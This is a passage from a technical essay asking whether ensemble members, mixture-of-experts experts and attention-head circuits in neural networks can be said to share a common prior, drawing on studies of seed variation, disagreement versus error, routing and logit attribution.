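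In the last phase, larger models converged again faster, while the smallest hardly did so and finished about as far apart as they had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be a certain size to learn a stable distribution. They also note that the last phase begins around when induction heads form. These parts of a transformer find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. Perhaps they stabilize training. But the learning rate of the Pythia models also stops rising at around step 2,000 and then declines, so smaller training steps might explain the change instead. The timing alone can't show which explanation is right, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the early rise in the learning rate may have affected their results.

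The pattern was broadly the same when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A set of BERT models also diverged and then slowly reconverged. No weights were published from their first 20,000 steps, when the two earlier phases would have occurred.

### Rare words and content words

The members agreed much more on some words than others. For common tokens, the divergence stayed fairly low after the models began to use context, but for rare tokens it rose steeply, and by the end of training the members were further apart than at the start. They also agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as "the" and "of". Because function words tend to be common, Fehlauer and colleagues also fitted a regression that included both frequency and part of speech, and its results supported both findings.

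This is roughly what we would expect if data gradually outweigh different starting points, as in the coin example, since a model sees a common word in many more contexts than a rare one. Comparisons with the start of training need some care, however, because untrained members agree about rare words by giving every token almost the same small probability. They lose this agreement as they learn about those words, because what they learn depends on the seed.

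### The same answers, and two runs that went wrong

The runs came from *PolyPythias*, which has ten runs at each of the five sizes. Its researchers tested agreement in a different way, by asking whether models with different seeds chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

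If chance agreement is 25%, for example, two models that choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions have a κ of 0.5.

Agreement with the original run peaked at a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, even though each model's own answers were becoming more settled. The researchers suspect the early peak came from all the models choosing the same wrong default answer. The plateau also suggests that members' probabilities for ordinary text can move closer together without their answers to questions matching more often.

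Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and their loss had jumped during training. The researchers used statistics of the weights to sort the stages of each run into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers skipped a state long before their scores dropped and later fell back to an earlier one.

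When an outlier disagrees with other members, the most likely explanation is that its training went wrong. We could still say it has a different prior, but that would add little. The outliers also complicate the comparison of sizes. If the two papers number the seeds in the same way, Fehlauer and colleagues included one outlier, which would appear in four of their ten pairs of 410-million-weight models and probably make models of that size look less alike than they usually are.

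Ensemble members can have a similar internal organization even when their predictions differ. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 million weights from four random seeds and mapped which parts of it helped or hindered the prediction of different kinds of token. The four maps were very similar, and so was the way they developed. But the maps grouped tokens into broad kinds, such as numbers and the beginnings of words, so two models with similar maps could still give a particular word very different probabilities.

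### When disagreement equals error

Two classifiers that are each wrong on about 10% of images can disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they make identical mistakes, to about 20%, if they are never wrong on the same image. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate samples tend to disagree about as often as each is wrong, which here would be about 10% of images. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for networks trained on exactly the same images. One of their experiments used 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 100 networks.

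| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

In the table, networks trained on entirely different images disagreed about 35% of the time. Training them on the same images lowered this by only about 5 percentage points.

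Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates must be equal, on average over seeds, if the ensemble as a whole is calibrated. Take a problem with two classes, "dog" and "not dog", and let q be the share of members that vote "dog" on an image. The ensemble is calibrated if a fraction q of the images with vote share q really are dogs. On those images, two members chosen at random disagree with probability

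q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Suppose a fraction q of the members vote "dog" on each image in a set, and a fraction q of those images are dogs. A member chosen at random misses each dog with probability 1 − q and calls each other image a dog with probability q, so its error rate is 2q(1 − q). Two members chosen at random disagree at the same rate, because the true label is "dog" as often as a second member's vote would be. If q is 70%, both rates are 42%. Since the rates match at every vote share, they also match overall.

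In this proof the vote shares are calibrated, but that does not give the members a common prior. If we treated each vote as a forecast of 0 or 1, two members that disagreed would each assign zero probability to the other's answer, which no common prior allows. The members are more like random draws from one posterior.

Real ensembles are only approximately calibrated. Jiang and colleagues show that the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed a certain measure of the ensemble's calibration error. For the networks in the table, that measure was between 0.04 and 0.10, and the actual gaps were between 0.01 and 0.03. A single pair of networks usually comes close to the average, so anyone with unlabeled images can estimate a network's error by training it twice. The proof does not explain why one pair is enough.

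The equality between disagreement and error can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one kind of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. Networks pretrained on a large, general image collection came close to equality except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking the calibration on a new data set requires labels, and someone who has labels can measure the error directly. In the worst case, every member labels every picture of a certain sheepdog a sheep, so their disagreement on those pictures is zero and their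 error is 100%.

### Why good predictors end up close together

Disagreement has a more general connection with error, which does not depend on calibration. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study predictors that output a number and measure disagreement by the average squared difference,

D(f₁, f₂) = E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²].

Let f̄ be the average of the two predictors and MSE the mean squared error. Expanding the squares gives

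D(f₁, f₂) = 2[MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2MSE(f̄)].

So two predictors can differ a lot only if averaging them would remove a lot of error. In the example with the two words, each member has a mean squared error of 0.17, and the average of their forecasts has an error of 0.13. The formula gives a mean squared difference of 2(0.34 − 0.26) = 0.16, which is right because the members' forecasts always differ by 0.4, and 0.4² = 0.16.

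The argument uses the average as an "anchor", and nobody has to build it. Suppose each member is a network with n hidden units that use the ReLU function. If we place the two networks side by side and average their outputs, the result is a network with 2n hidden units, so its error cannot be lower than the lowest error that any network of that size can achieve. Call this R₂ₙ, and let Rₙ be the lowest possible error with n units. If each member's error is within ε of Rₙ, then

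D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4(Rₙ − R₂ₙ + ε).

Two nearly optimal networks must make similar predictions if doubling their size would barely reduce the error. If Rₙ is 0.200, R₂ₙ is 0.195 and ε is 0.001, D is at most 0.024. That still allows a typical difference of about 0.15 between the two forecasts. The bound therefore guarantees close agreement only when the gain from doubling is very small.

The bound reaches zero only if both ε and the gain from doubling do. The gain must eventually become small, because error cannot fall below zero. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, some size no greater than 2^(1/α) has a gain of at most α. For α = 0.01, this limit is 2¹⁰⁰ units, which is too large to be useful in practice. Eaton and colleagues get a better estimate from scaling laws, the empirical finding that the gap between error and its minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−γ), with γ typically between 0.05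 and 0.5 for large networks. The gain from doubling then shrinks at the same rate. Halving the gain takes a network 4 times as large if γ is 0.5, but about a million times as large if γ is 0.05.

The requirement on ε is harder to check. Rₙ is the lowest error of any network with n hidden units, however they are connected, and gradient descent does not guarantee an error close to it. At training step 2,000, language models are still far from the lowest error their size allows, so the bound is compatible with the sharp divergence at that stage. Similar bounds hold for some other methods, including regression trees and gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by adding a series of small corrections. The bounds also extend from squared error to other strongly convex losses.

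The bound holds even if the members start from different weights and train on different examples, as long as the examples come from the same distribution. The members don't have to be accurate either. For example, two networks that always forecast 0.5 for a fair coin agree perfectly, though neither can predict a toss. The members agree because each is close to the best predictor that the loss and the data allow. The proof doesn't use the priors they had before training, so this kind of agreement isn't evidence that those priors were the same.

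### What equal test scores leave open

Both MSE and D are averages over the training distribution. In the earlier example of networks that learned from red squares and blue circles, suppose that one image in 10,000 is a blue square. If one member gives every blue square a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, their disagreement adds only 0.0001 to D. If the distribution contains no blue squares, this disagreement adds nothing.

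*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this problem widely known. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal such differences. The shape rule and the color rule are a minimal example, and the seed comparison at the end of the previous section is a real one, since the seed affected accuracy only on out-of-distribution inputs.

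Training on more data could reduce underspecification. If one image in a thousand distinguishes two rules, increasing the sample from 1,000 images to 10,000 cuts the chance that it contains no such image from 37% to about 0.005%. More data do not help if the source never produces such an image. A larger network may also have more ways to fit the same data if it can represent more rules.

The faster reconvergence of larger Pythia models is encouraging, but Fehlauer and colleagues measured it on text from the same collection as the training data, so it may not hold on less familiar text. Rivière and Trott (2025) ran a more relevant experiment in *Start Making Sense(s)*, which studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for attention heads (units that control which earlier tokens a model draws on)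 that connected the noun to the word that settled its meaning. Then they put extra words between the two, or used a verb as the clue instead of an adjective. In the model with 14 million weights, the heads they had found worked poorly after these changes. In the model with 410 million weights, several heads still connected the noun to the clue. This suggests that the larger model had learned a more general rule, but they compared only one run of each size, so it doesn't show whether another run of the same size would have learned the same rule.

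All these language models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. *PolyPythias* mentions a set of ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights, trained from different seeds, but their intermediate weights are not public. Training a very large model many times would be extremely expensive, and extrapolating from 410 million weights to models of that size would be risky. The trend with size might continue on familiar text while differences persist on unusual inputs.

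### Agreement in error

Members that agree may all be right or all be making the same mistake. The early peak in κ probably comes from shared mistakes, as does the sharp fall in divergence before step 256, when the models had learned how common each token was but still ignored the context.

Suppose two ensemble members each misclassify 10% of images in a two-class task. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of images, and they would be wrong 1.2% of the time when they agreed. If they instead disagree on 10% of images, the same as their error rate, each is wrong alone on 5% and both are wrong on another 5%, so they share half their mistakes. When they agree, they are then wrong 5.6% of the time. Someone who treats the second member's agreement as independent confirmation will be overconfident.

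Even this much overlap need not come from a shared bias. Suppose 80% of the images are easy and both members get them right, while on the other 20% each member guesses independently and is right half the time. Each member is then wrong on 10% of all the images, and both are wrong on 5%, as before. Their mistakes overlap this much because they all fall on the same hard images.

Images on which most members choose the same wrong answer are better evidence of a shared bias. In a two-class problem, these are the images where the error rate exceeds the rate of disagreement. Jiang and colleagues report that in real networks the error rate is higher than the rate of disagreement on a significant fraction of images and lower on another fraction, which does not fit the simple division into easy and hard images. These differences roughly cancel out, so the overall rates can be nearly equal.

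Models that don't belong to the same ensemble can also share mistakes. Eaton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gorecki and Hardt, which found that 50 large language models agreed on prediction tasks much more than they would have if their errors were random. Eaton and colleagues think their theorem may help explain this, since models close to the best possible predictor of the same data will be close to one another even where that predictor is wrong.

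A shared mistake can also come from the data. If the training text repeats a popular misconception far more often than it corrects it, members with very different priors will all learn to give the misconception a high probability. The mistake can instead come from something the members shared before training, such as an architecture that inclines every network toward color. The agreement reflects a shared prior only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter could train a different architecture on the same data. If the new networks make the same mistake, the data are the likelier cause, though the two architectures might share an inclination. If the mistake disappears, the original architecture probably contributed to it.

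## Experts in a mixture-of-experts model

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model train together, unlike the members of an ensemble, which usually train separately, each on all of the data. How much each expert learns from an example depends on the others, so the experts can receive very different training even though they share a loss and a data set.

### How experts divide the data

The classical design dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described a system in which a gating network assigns each expert a weight for the current input. Let gᵢ be the weight of expert i, where the weights sum to one, and let pᵢ be the probability that expert i gives to the correct output. The loss is −log Σ gᵢpᵢ. When gradient descent adjusts expert i, it scales the adjustment by the expert's responsibility for the example,

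rᵢ = gᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼpⱼ.

If two experts have equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct output, their responsibilities are 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The training example therefore counts three times as much for the first expert as for the second.

This formula is Bayes' rule. The weight gᵢ is the prior probability that expert i produced the output, and rᵢ is the posterior probability. But this prior is about the experts and belongs to the whole mixture, so it isn't a prior the experts share.

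Jacobs and colleagues preferred this loss to one that compares the target with the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Under the weighted-sum loss, each expert has to correct whatever error the others leave, and as a result many experts contribute to every case. For example, if the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 14 and 6, their average is exactly right, so neither expert changes. The mixture loss instead moves both outputs toward 10.

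Small initial differences between experts can grow quickly. Suppose half of the targets are 2 and half are −2, the input doesn't indicate which, and the weights stay equal. Let pᵢ be the normal density with variance 1 centered on expert i's output. Two experts start with outputs of 0.1 and −0.1. In each round, each expert's output moves to the average of the targets, weighted by that expert's responsibilities.

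| Round | First expert's output | Its responsibility for targets of 2 | Its responsibility for targets of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second expert's outputs are the same with the sign reversed. Gradient descent moves in the same direction in smaller steps. If both experts had started at 0, they would have stayed there. If their starting outputs had been swapped, each would have ended up with the other's targets. The seed therefore determines which data each expert learns from, whereas the members of an ensemble all train on the same examples whatever the seed.

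Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight experts to distinguish four vowels by two resonance frequencies of the voice. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary between vowels. At first all the boundaries moved toward the best position for a single expert handling all four vowels. Then some experts began to get more of their error from one pair of similar vowels than from the other, and the boundaries separated. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with mixture weights of practically zero. These unused experts were in the same system and had access to the same data, but by the end the loss hardly affected them.

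### An expert as a Bayesian who learns the route

Suppose a router chooses one expert for each photograph, based only on the photograph. It sends daytime pictures to expert 1 and night-time pictures to expert 2. Among pictures of animals with a certain silhouette, the animal is a dog in 80% of the daytime pictures and 30% of the night-time ones, and a fox in the rest. The loss scores each expert's own output on the pictures it receives, so the best probabilities of "dog" for this silhouette are 0.8 for expert 1 and 0.3 for expert 2.

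Both numbers follow from the distribution of all the photographs. Conditioning on a picture being routed to expert 1 gives 0.8, and conditioning on it being routed to expert 2 gives 0.3. So the experts have a common prior, and their numbers differ because of the routing.

This reading requires that examples be assigned to experts independently of their labels. In the classical mixture, the assignment depends on the label, because an expert's responsibility for an example depends on how well it predicted the target. The experts that ended up near 2 and −2 each learned from targets selected for their values. A Bayesian who knew only the distribution of targets would have expected an average of 0. The mixture can be accurate because it gives each expert half the weight, but neither expert's output is a sensible forecast by itself.

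Even when routing depends only on the input, the common prior covers only the inputs that an expert receives. If an engineer sent a daytime picture to expert 2, the expert might output 0.3, 0.8 or 0.01, because training never penalized its outputs on such pictures. The common prior wouldn't determine the correct output either, because it assigns zero probability to a daytime picture reaching expert 2.

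Averaging experts can therefore reduce accuracy, although averaging ensemble members often improves it. If expert 1 correctly forecasts 0.8 for the daytime silhouette and expert 2 outputs 0.3, an equal average gives 0.55. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analyzes two experts that are each accurate on one half of the input range and poor on the other. If their errors on their own halves are small enough, sending each input to the expert for that half is more accurate than any fixed weighted average of the two.

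### Experts inside a transformer

In a sparse transformer, experts are blocks within a layer. For each token, a router scores the layer's experts, picks a few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

h = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

Here x is the list of activations that enters the layer, Eᵢ(x) is the list of numbers that expert i outputs, and the sum covers only the chosen experts, whose weights gᵢ sum to one. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts and uses eight experts per layer for each token. A token passes through 384 experts before the model produces a forecast, and each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight.

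No expert outputs a probability. The layer adds its result to a stream of activations that later layers use, and only the end of the network converts the stream into token probabilities. The loss also no longer makes the chosen experts compete as Jacobs and colleagues intended. The layer adds these experts' outputs together, so one expert can cancel another's error, as in the example with 14 and 6, and no expert's output has its own target.

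Some smaller models come closer to the classical design. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each expert outputs a score for every class, which could be converted into a probability. However, the classification loss is applied to a weighted sum of the experts' scores, so it does not make any single expert's scores accurate.

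Engineers usually add a second loss to stop the router from making little use of most experts, as the gating network did in the vowel experiment. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) gives the standard form as αN Σ fₑPₑ, where N is the number of experts, fₑ is the fraction of inputs that expert e receives, Pₑ is its average routing probability, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one chosen per input, the penalty is α if all the experts get equal shares and 4α if one gets everything. The inputs an expert learns from therefore depend on this penalty as well as on how useful the expert is for them.

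### Forcing another route

Attributing a belief to a route would require fixing the input and the weights, replacing the chosen experts with others, running the rest of the network, and comparing the resulting forecasts. Yoon and colleagues did most of this. They took correct model-written solutions to hard mathematics problems and, at each token, compared the router's choice in one layer with 32 alternatives that used the same number of experts. They drew the alternatives at random, favoring experts with high router scores, and recorded the probability of the actual next token under each route.

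The results below are for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Yoon and colleagues grouped the tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes, calling them "confident" above 90%, "ambiguous" above 50% and up to 90%, and "fragile" at 50% or below.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Probability under the router's choice | Probability under the best of the 33 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
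| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For most tokens the route through the experts hardly matters, but on fragile tokens the best route beat the router's choice by 20.4 percentage points. The corresponding gaps were 11.8 points in GPT-OSS-20B, 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 20.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B.

Some gap between the router's choice and the best route is inevitable, because the researchers used the correct token to identify the best route. If 33 routes gave probabilities that varied randomly around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would average about 61%. But the router chose the best route on only 0.8% of fragile tokens, while picking at random would find it on 3%. Yoon and colleagues also retrained the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's weights. This changed how often two of the models solved competition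 problems, so at least some of the errors seem to come from the routing.

All 33 routes receive the same activations, so they would make the same forecast if they were Bayesians with a common prior. On fragile tokens, their forecasts differ. As Yoon and colleagues explain, the prediction loss evaluates only the route that the model used, and its gradient is zero for any expert outside that route. An alternative route may combine experts that have rarely or never been used together on such a token. Its forecast may differ from that of the route used only because training never corrected it.

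A more complete test would compare the probabilities that different routes give to all tokens, for example with the KL divergence, because two routes can give the correct next token the same probability and still differ on all the others. The test would also check whether each commonly used route's predictions are calibrated on the tokens the router sends along it.

Matching forecasts would not show that two routes use the same experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) argues that if two routes differ in one expert, and the two differing experts have equal weights and the same output for the current input, the routes produce the same token probabilities. Those two experts might behave quite differently on other inputs.

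Different experts can also produce similar layer outputs. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examines models made by merging existing ones, which changes some of the routes. For each changed route, it compares the experts that were dropped with those that replaced them. Even the most similar pair had an average cosine similarity of only 0.041 to 0.096, depending on the setting, but the whole layer's outputs under the two routes had an average similarity of 0.896 to 0.976. In *HDA-MoE* (2026), replacing a chosen expert other than the top-ranked one with an expert that had narrowly missed selection left an average similarity of 0.949.

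These high figures partly reflect the experts that did not change. Suppose eight experts have equal weights, and their outputs are equally large and unrelated to one another. Replacing one with another such expert still leaves a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. The study of merged models controlled for this by testing random routes with the same overlap and weights, which scored 0.112 to 0.147 lower than the real ones. So some of the similarity does come from which experts the router picks. These figures compare layer outputs, though, and a small change in a layer's output could still change the model's prediction when two tokens are almost equally likely.

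### Specialization and redundancy

For an expert, the event "this input came to me" usually stands for a mixture of many conditions, which makes it harder to interpret than if each expert handled one subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) tests this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often describe. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted its use and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have one group, but the average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly published model from 2024. The features of one expert were still more closely related than arbitrary collections of features would be.

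Yoon and colleagues report that analyses from 2022 and 2024 found that routing settles early in training and changes little afterward. They attribute this to the lack of a gradient for unused routes, which leaves training to refine the existing pattern with no direct way to discover a better one. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also finds that routing settles early, especially when the model trains on the same data repeatedly. It notes that experts that receive separate sets of tokens may still learn similar functions. It measures specialization by how much the loss rises when one expert's output is removed. The rise was larger in models that had trained on more repetitions of their data, and smaller in models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

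Experts can also become redundant because they receive similar tokens. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) finds that most redundancy appears early in training, when the assignment of tokens to experts is least stable, and argues that the pressure to use all experts equally makes it worse.

Chaudhari and colleagues studied how the initial routing affects what experts learn. They trained small models to compress artificial inputs and reconstruct them. Such models often use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The researchers trained 100 models with ten experts each, using ordinary random starting weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature free of interference, 387 had one, and 152 had two or more. An expert with one such feature handled 9.6% of all inputs, but 67.2% of the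 inputs in which only that feature was present. When the researchers set the router's starting weights so that each expert began with particular features, the second figure rose to 100%. Each expert tended to represent the most important of its initial features with the least interference. This fits the example with targets of 2 and −2, in which a slight initial advantage determines what each expert becomes. Chaudhari and colleagues caution, however, that their toy models may not resemble large transformers.

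Hua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Expert*, measure redundancy across a whole model. They run every expert on the same set of tokens and calculate the covariance matrix of its outputs, which records the directions in which the outputs vary. The similarity of two experts is the cosine between their covariance matrices. Hua and colleagues describe this as linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA), a standard way to compare activations. They put all the similarities into a matrix, calculate its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_E for E experts, and define redundancy as the eigenvalues' Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality:

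ρ = Σᵢⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ| / (2E Σᵢ λᵢ).

Four experts with no similarity to one another have eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1, so ρ is 0. If they form two identical pairs with no similarity between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and ρ is 0.5 because half the experts duplicate the other half.

Hua and colleagues used this metric to compare ordinary models, in which every layer has its own experts, with models that share most of their experts across layers. The models had 12 to 24 layers, and each token used eight experts per layer. Sharing reduced the loss and ρ, and models with shared experts matched ordinary ones while using only 70 to 80% as many experts. This suggests that different layers of an ordinary model learn some of the same things.

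Experts can have a high ρ and still disagree, because negating all of an expert's outputs leaves their covariance matrix unchanged. Two experts whose outputs are always exact opposites therefore have a similarity of 1. The covariance matrix also does not record which token produced which output. Kim and colleagues use the more usual form of linear CKA, which compares experts token by token, but it would also give these two experts a similarity of 1. In a layer that adds its experts' outputs, the two would push the forecast in opposite directions, so ρ is of little use for judging whether experts' beliefs are compatible.

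### Why an accurate mixture need not identify its experts

Suppose half of all cases are positive, the inputs do not help predict which, and a classical mixture gives two experts equal weights. The mixture forecasts 0.5 whether both experts output 0.5 or one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1. The two mixtures have the same loss on every case, and gradient descent on the average loss changes neither.

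In the first mixture, the experts agree. In the second, a bet between the two experts would have positive expected value for each, by its own probabilities, in every case, so they have no common prior. Two mixtures can therefore make identical predictions even though the experts share a prior in only one of them, and no amount of data on a mixture's predictions would show whether its experts share one.

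Numerical targets reveal more about the experts, because the spread of the targets depends on the experts' outputs. If the outputs are 2 and −2, with normal noise of variance 1 around each, the targets form two visible clusters. If the outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, the clusters merge, and the targets differ from those of a single expert at 0 mainly in having a variance of 1.01 instead of 1. Estimating a variance of 1 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 20,000 observations, while estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.1 takes only 100.

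In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study this problem for mixtures with a known number of experts, k, and normal noise of known variance. Let Δ be the average distance between the outputs of the two most similar experts. With n observations, the error in the mixture's overall distribution shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), however close the experts are. The bound on the error in recovering the individual experts is larger by a factor of Δ^(−(2k−2)). If Δ is 0.1, this factor is 100 for two experts and a million for four.

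When a router activates only K experts at a time, the exponent in the bound becomes 2K − 2 on the inputs where those experts are active. With two of four experts active, the factor falls from a million to 100. With one active expert, the factor disappears because a single function produces each output. But that result applies only to the function in use on each input. Recovering an expert's behavior over all inputs requires further assumptions, including that enough inputs reach it. Likewise, in the photograph example, the data determine only what each expert should output on the pictures it receives.

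Nguyen and colleagues prove upper bounds and leave open whether the exponents are the best possible. Their theorems don't cover transformer experts, whose outputs pass through later layers before the loss applies. Identifying such experts from the model's predictions is probably even harder, because the later layers can compensate for changes in an expert's output. Researchers can inspect an expert's weights to learn what function it computes, but not to learn which part of the model's forecast counts as that expert's belief.

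### Experts that begin as copies

Experts do not have to start from different random weights. In upcycling, engineers take a trained dense model, which has no separate experts, copy one of its blocks several times to make the experts, and add a router. At first all the experts compute the same function E. If the weights of the chosen experts sum to one, every route then has the output

Σ gᵢE(x) = E(x),

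so forcing a different route changes nothing.

From then on, the experts can diverge because they receive different tokens or have different weights in the sum. Two copies with the same weights and the same updates would remain identical. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (Park and Park, 2025) addresses this problem in a related method that copies individual experts during training. The method duplicates an expert when its gradients become unusually large and point in directions almost unrelated to its current weights. The copy gets the full update, and the original gets only the part aligned with its existing weights.

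The router's weights for the two experts also start out nearly the same, so Park and Park add a penalty equal to the squared cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. The penalty encourages the router to send the two experts different tokens. Park and Park warn that the copies might remain redundant without it. The method also removes a recently added expert if switching it off does not raise the loss.

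Experts copied from the same block might agree more on tokens they rarely receive than experts that started from random weights, because each may keep some of the original block's behavior on those tokens. But training an expert on the tokens it does receive also changes its output on others. Sending tokens to experts the router didn't choose, at several checkpoints during training, would show how long the initial agreement lasts.

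## Circuits inside one network

In an ordinary transformer, every circuit runs on every token and the network adds up their outputs, unlike in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to only a few experts. The smallest circuits researchers study are usually single attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head does not output a probability, so before asking whether two heads share a prior, we need a way to turn a head's output into a forecast and a reason to treat that forecast as the head's belief rather than just an intermediate result.

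### How a forecast adds up

A transformer keeps the activations for each token in a list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list twice. The attention block, which contains the layer's heads, adds aˡ, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's activations separately, adds mˡ. The stream after layer l is therefore

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so each logit is a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks. Direct logit attribution calculates each contribution by multiplying that head's or block's output by the matrix. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) also splits a head's contribution by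 source token, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens.

The method leaves out indirect effects, in which a head changes what later layers do. The network rescales the stream just before the unembedding, so researchers have to hold that scale fixed for the contributions to add up. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often report the difference between a head's contributions to two candidate answers.

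### The loss scores only the sum

Suppose two circuits contribute to the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no".

| Contributions | Total | Probability of "yes" | Probabilities if converted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 and 0.27 |
| +1 and +1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 and 0.73 |

The loss is the same in both rows, as in the earlier spam example. When the answer is "yes", gradient descent pushes every circuit's contribution upward with a strength of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. A loss on the second circuit alone would push its −1 upward with a strength of 0.73. If "yes" is right in 88% of such cases, the average push on each circuit is zero, so training does nothing to make the second circuit's output a sensible forecast by itself. That output may have settled at −1 only because the first circuit overshoots. In that case the −1 is a correction that lowers the predicted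 probability from 0.95 to 0.88, and converting it to a probability of 0.27 misrepresents it.

Circuits that agree perfectly can also look miscalibrated when each is read separately. Suppose both circuits in the second row respond to the same cue, and "yes" is right 88% of the time when that cue is present. Either circuit alone would have to add 2 to the log-odds of "yes" to be calibrated. Trained together, they can add 1 each, so each one's separate forecast is 73%.

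Adding logits is also how a Bayesian combines evidence. If several pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, then

posterior log odds = prior log odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios.

On this reading, a contribution of −1 is evidence that multiplies the odds by 0.37, and two circuits with opposite signs differ only in which way their evidence points. A conflict between circuits therefore has at least three possible descriptions. The circuits may have different priors, they may share a prior but have different evidence, or they may be parts of one calculation and have no beliefs of their own.

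### Heads that supply different evidence

Chughtai and colleagues studied how Pythia-2.8b completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many country names, whatever the subject. A third group does both, and the MLP blocks raise the scores of countries in general. Most of these mechanisms are not enough on their own to produce the right answer, but all of them raise the score of "Italy".

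For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "Italy", "Rome", "Spain" and "tennis". A subject head adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". Either head alone would give "Italy" a probability of 0.44, and together they give it 0.78. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities and saw two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would also arrive at 0.78.

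The subject heads also "misfire". When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, a head still raises "basketball". A Bayesian who knew only the subject would do the same. Heads divide up the evidence even more clearly in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), where a model solves a digit puzzle with rows, columns and boxes. One head lowers the logits of digits that already appear in certain columns, and another does the same for certain rows. Each head enforces one of the puzzle's constraints, so two heads can move a digit's logit in opposite directions without any difference in priors.

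A circuit's contribution can be read as evidence only approximately, as a toy example from Chughtai and colleagues illustrates. A network could recognize multiples of 6 by adding 1 for even numbers, 1 for multiples of 3, and −1.5 for every number. The total is positive only for multiples of 6. If the contribution of the circuit for even numbers matched the strength of the evidence, it would be hugely negative for odd numbers, because an odd number cannot be a multiple of 6. The circuit instead contributes 0 for odd numbers, and the network still classifies every number correctly.

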